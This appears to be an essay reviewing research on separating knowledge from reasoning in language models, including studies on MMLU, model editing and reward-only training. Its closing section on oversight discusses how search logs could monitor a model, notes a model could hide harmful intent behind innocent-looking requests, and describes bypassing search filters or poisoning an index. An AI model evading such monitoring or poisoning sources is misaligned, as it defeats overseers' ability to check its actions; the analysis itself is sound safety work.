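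Yang, Gao and Wu, in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), had 15 models answer the multiple-choice questions in MMLU twice, once immediately and once after reasoning step by step. They treat the accuracy of the immediate answers, *A*, as a measure of knowledge, and the change after reasoning as a measure of reasoning. A model can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one, so if *c* is the share of wrong answers it corrects and *s* the share of right answers it spoils,

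$$\text{change} = c(1-A) - sA$$

| Model | Immediate accuracy | Accuracy after reasoning | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 53.9% | 50.0% | 29.9% | 32.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 67.8% | 71.8% | 36.5% | 11.4% |
| Qwen 32B | 79.5% | 81.1% | 33.9% | 6.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 77.7% | 85.6% | 54.6% | 5.5% |

The smallest model gained 13.8 points from corrections and lost 17.7 by spoiling right answers, so it would have done better not to reason at all. From there to Qwen 32B, immediate accuracy rose by 25.6 points, while the change from reasoning improved by only 5.4. Yang and colleagues conclude that larger size helps knowledge more than reasoning. (Their closing section has this the wrong way round, apparently by mistake.)

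This result fits the idea that large models use their extra parameters mostly for facts, but the measure is crude. A large model can do a simple sum or inference without writing out the steps, and the measure counts this as knowledge. A large model also makes fewer mistakes at first, so it has fewer to correct.

QwQ 32B is better evidence that reasoning can be separated from knowledge. It is the same size as Qwen 32B but was trained specifically to reason. It corrected far more of its wrong answers than Qwen 32B did, although its immediate answers were slightly worse. Reasoning can evidently improve a lot without more parameters or, as far as we can tell from this test, more facts.

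Reasoning can't replace missing facts, though. On average, it raised the 15 models' scores by 19.0 points in mathematics and lowered them by 3.0 points in political science.

Yang and colleagues also conclude that knowledge sits in a model's lower layers and reasoning in its higher ones, because activity in the two modes was similar in the lower layers but different in the higher ones. But the two modes produce different text, so the higher layers would probably differ anyway. Tang and Yang's results are also evidence against this conclusion, since learning new facts changed the last layers of Qwen3-4B most.

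A developer can also train a model to separate memory from reasoning in its writing. For *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write step-by-step answers and put a special token before each step to mark it as memory or reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 82.3% on three tests after training on these answers, compared with 75.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers shuffled the labels, it still averaged 79.8%, so about two-thirds of the improvement didn't depend on labeling the steps correctly.

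The trained model also labeled its steps imperfectly. GPT-4o mini judged that 89–94% of the steps the model labeled "memory" contained factual knowledge, but that only 71–78% of those it labeled "reasoning" were really reasoning. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of inference may not divide neatly into the two types. Even accurate labels would separate only the sentences the model writes, because the same weights produce both types.

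In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found patterns of activity inside the model that control the balance between recall and reasoning. Adjusting these patterns changed the model's performance on reasoning tasks. This is evidence of a switch between two ways of working, but the facts could still be stored in the same weights the model uses to reason.

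Merullo and colleagues came closest to removing memory itself. Their edit preserved the model's logical reasoning but reduced its arithmetic performance by about a third. Recall of rare facts declined most. Accuracy in naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy in naming countries' largest cities hardly changed.

In one problem, the model had to find the total number of sheep in three cities. Both the original and the edited model correctly worked out that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but the original added these up to 260 and the edited one got 220. A calculator would fix that error, so losing arithmetic matters less for a model with tools. On one logic problem, the edit changed a wrong answer to a right one.

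The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, and it didn't make the model smaller, because the edited tables of weights kept their size. Merullo and colleagues expect that further training could bring some of the memories back. They tentatively suggest that developers might be able to train smaller models that specialize in reasoning.

### What a model needs to know to use a search engine

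Looking up every fact would be slow and create many chances for error. If each lookup returns the right fact with probability *r*, and errors are independent, then all *n* lookups succeed with probability *r*<sup>n</sup>. At 95% per lookup, the chance that all succeed is 60% for ten lookups and 36% for twenty.

Karpathy accepts that a core needs some knowledge. He told Patel that a model that looks up everything can't reason internally, so it should contain a basic curriculum but leave out esoteric material. This proposal is more modest and more plausible than a model without facts. The facts it would leave out are roughly those that Merullo and colleagues' edit removed and that small models recall least reliably anyway.

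Background knowledge also helps a model recognize whether a page answers the question. The kilometer markers along the Rhine start at Constance, where the river leaves the lake, and run to about 1,036 at the Dutch coast. A model that finds this number could easily report it as the Rhine's length if it hasn't learned that the river rises farther upstream, in the Alps.

False pages are harder for a model to handle, especially when they agree. During the decades when atlases wrongly gave the Rhine's length as 1,320 km, a search would have returned that figure repeatedly. Suppose each source is right 90% of the time, and wrong sources all make the same mistake. If three independent sources agree, the odds that they are right are 9³ to 1, a probability of about 99.9%. If two of them copied the third, the probability is only 90%. To tell these cases apart, a model has to know something about where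 the sources got their figures.

Good habits can make up for some missing knowledge. A novice can learn to ask about side effects without knowing which drug has them, and a model could similarly check a river's length against older books, as Kremer did. But the model would need a reason to check that figure rather than the thousands of others it reads.

A model may fail at a task even when it is given the facts it needs. In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave models the complete rules of two obscure programming languages, with worked examples, and asked for simple programs. In one language, which has only eight commands, GPT-4o printed a two-letter word correctly 13% of the time after ten examples, and o1 did so 65% of the time. Asked to sort five items, GPT-4o never succeeded and o1 succeeded 1% of the time. In the other language,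 Befunge, GPT-4o printed every word correctly after ten examples, but neither model could write a program for factorials.

Both models could easily sort a list in Python, so they knew the method. They also had the new rules in front of them, but they lacked practice in combining the two. Newer models would probably do much better, but looking up the rules of an unfamiliar subject with a search tool doesn't give a model that practice.

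### Does knowledge get in the way?

Karpathy argues that a model might reason better if it remembered less. People are bad at memorizing, so they have to look for general patterns, while language models can rely on what they have memorized. His example comes from building nanochat, a simple program for training a chatbot. He had written his own routine for coordinating eight graphics cards, and the coding models kept suggesting the standard component instead.

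Morris and colleagues offer some support for the general idea. Their models memorized examples until they ran out of capacity, and only then began to learn patterns that worked on new text. But large-scale pre-training already goes far beyond that point. The researchers mention an eight-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. It could memorize only 3.6 gigabytes, roughly 2,000 times less, so it already has to find patterns.

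Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, doubts that knowledge hinders reasoning and thinks that where it does, the reasoner lacks skill. That seems a fair reading of the nanochat example, because a programmer who knew the standard component and reasoned well would see that Karpathy had replaced it on purpose.

Reasoning may also need the knowledge that a smaller model would leave out. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, Goedecke points out that people learn methods from concrete examples, and suspects that a model stripped of the examples would lose the methods too. He adds that broad concepts may need a large model, citing Anthropic research in which questions about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, but also "animal" and "pet" patterns in a large one.

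In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues estimated which pre-training documents had most influenced a model's answers. For factual questions, these documents often contained the answer and differed from question to question. For mathematical questions of the same type, the same documents tended to influence the answers each time. They usually showed how to get the answer, for example with a formula or some code, but didn't contain the answer itself.

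A model seems to learn methods and answers from largely different documents, so a developer could in principle keep the documents that teach methods and drop those that supply answers. But the model still learns methods from text, so cutting too much of it would remove the methods too. The facts in the training examples may not need to be true. Training on examples about invented people made Kabra and colleagues' models better at real questions, although the models had first learned language from ordinary text.

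Karpathy says that knowledge and examples of reasoning are intertwined in today's training data, according to The Decoder's *AI models might need to scale down to scale up again*. He hopes large models can separate the two, and he expects each generation of models to prepare better data for the next. He thinks even a model with 1.5 billion parameters could be smart if its training set were perfect.

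Research on human expertise gives a reason not to leave too many facts out of that training set. In a 1973 experiment, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master did much better than weaker players when the position came from a real game, but not when the pieces were placed at random. The master recognized familiar arrangements. A search engine is a poor substitute for this ability, because a player has to recognize an arrangement before looking it up.

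However, such patterns are closer to skill than to encyclopedic knowledge. A chess master can forget who won the 1927 world championship and still play well. A cognitive core could keep the patterns and leave out facts like that one, but it might then need far more than a billion parameters.

### Learning to reason by reward alone

Han and colleagues think that removing facts after pre-training is too late. A model that learns by predicting text can exploit words that often occur together instead of learning the reasoning behind them. They want to replace pre-training on text with reinforcement learning, so that the model learns to reason by solving problems, with no teacher to copy.

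Han and colleagues use the board game Go as a precedent. DeepMind's AlphaGo first imitated human games and then improved by reinforcement learning. Its successor, AlphaZero, started from random play, used no human games, and became stronger than AlphaGo. In an experiment on a small Go board, Han and colleagues found that an agent that started by imitating experts explored less in later training.

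Language is much harder to learn this way, because a random model almost never does anything worth rewarding. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, the chance of producing one particular ten-token answer at random is about one in 10⁴⁶. With ten symbols, it is one in ten billion. Han and colleagues therefore propose to build up gradually:

1. Train the model by reward on artificial tasks with very few symbols.
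2. Make the tasks harder and add symbols until the model can move on to ordinary language.
3. Keep facts in a separate memory, and train the model to read from it and write to it.
4. Let the model see only a short stretch of text at a time, so that it has fewer accidental patterns to exploit.

This would avoid leakage from a teacher, since there is no teacher. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and everything a player needs is on the board. A question about eye drops has none of these advantages. The model also has to learn what words mean, which probably requires learning many facts about the things they refer to.

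The comments on *A Technique of Pure Reason* contain less drastic ideas. One is to give the model the relevant facts along with each piece of training text, so that it gains little by storing them. In distillation, the teacher could write out those facts, both during training and when the student is in use. Another idea is to use an objective such as reverse KL, though Tang and Yang's random tables suggest that this would only slow the learning of facts.

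### What oversight would gain

Boris the Brave expects pure reasoners to help with AI control (preventing a model from doing harm even if its goals are bad) but not with alignment (giving it good goals). A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, but its requests for facts are harder to fake, because it needs to ask for the facts it doesn't have.

A log of requests also makes individual claims easier to check. When the planner worked out the age of the youngest chess grandmaster, anyone with the log could have repeated the search for his date of birth and redone the subtraction. A model that answers "16" from memory gives the reader no search or calculation to check.

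Most mistakes may be errors of reasoning, though, which even a perfect record of sources would not reveal. When GPT-4o sorted the mistakes of the model that Jin and colleagues trained to label its steps, it attributed 78–98% of them to reasoning, depending on the test. The log also records what a model requested but not why. A request for the date of a company's next payroll looks the same whether the model is preparing the payroll or planning to divert it. And the log is complete only if the model lacks the facts it doesn't request, which is hard to establish for any model with ordinary pre-training.

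The search tool would become the main safeguard on access to dangerous knowledge. This has practical advantages over unlearning, which further training can often undo, as Lee and colleagues found. An operator can block a page at once, without retraining the model, and can give a licensed laboratory more access than the public.

But the restriction would apply only where the operator controls the tool. Anyone who can download the model's weights can connect the model to a different search engine or paste in the missing documents. A strong reasoner might also combine harmless-looking pages to work out information the filter was meant to block, so a model that reasons better would need a stricter filter.

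Whoever controls the search tool also controls which facts the model relies on. If an operator or an attacker changes a figure in the index, a model that stores few facts has nothing of its own to check it against. Developers could reduce this risk by requiring independent sources for important claims and letting outsiders inspect the index. They would also have to protect the search logs, because others could learn a lot about users from them.
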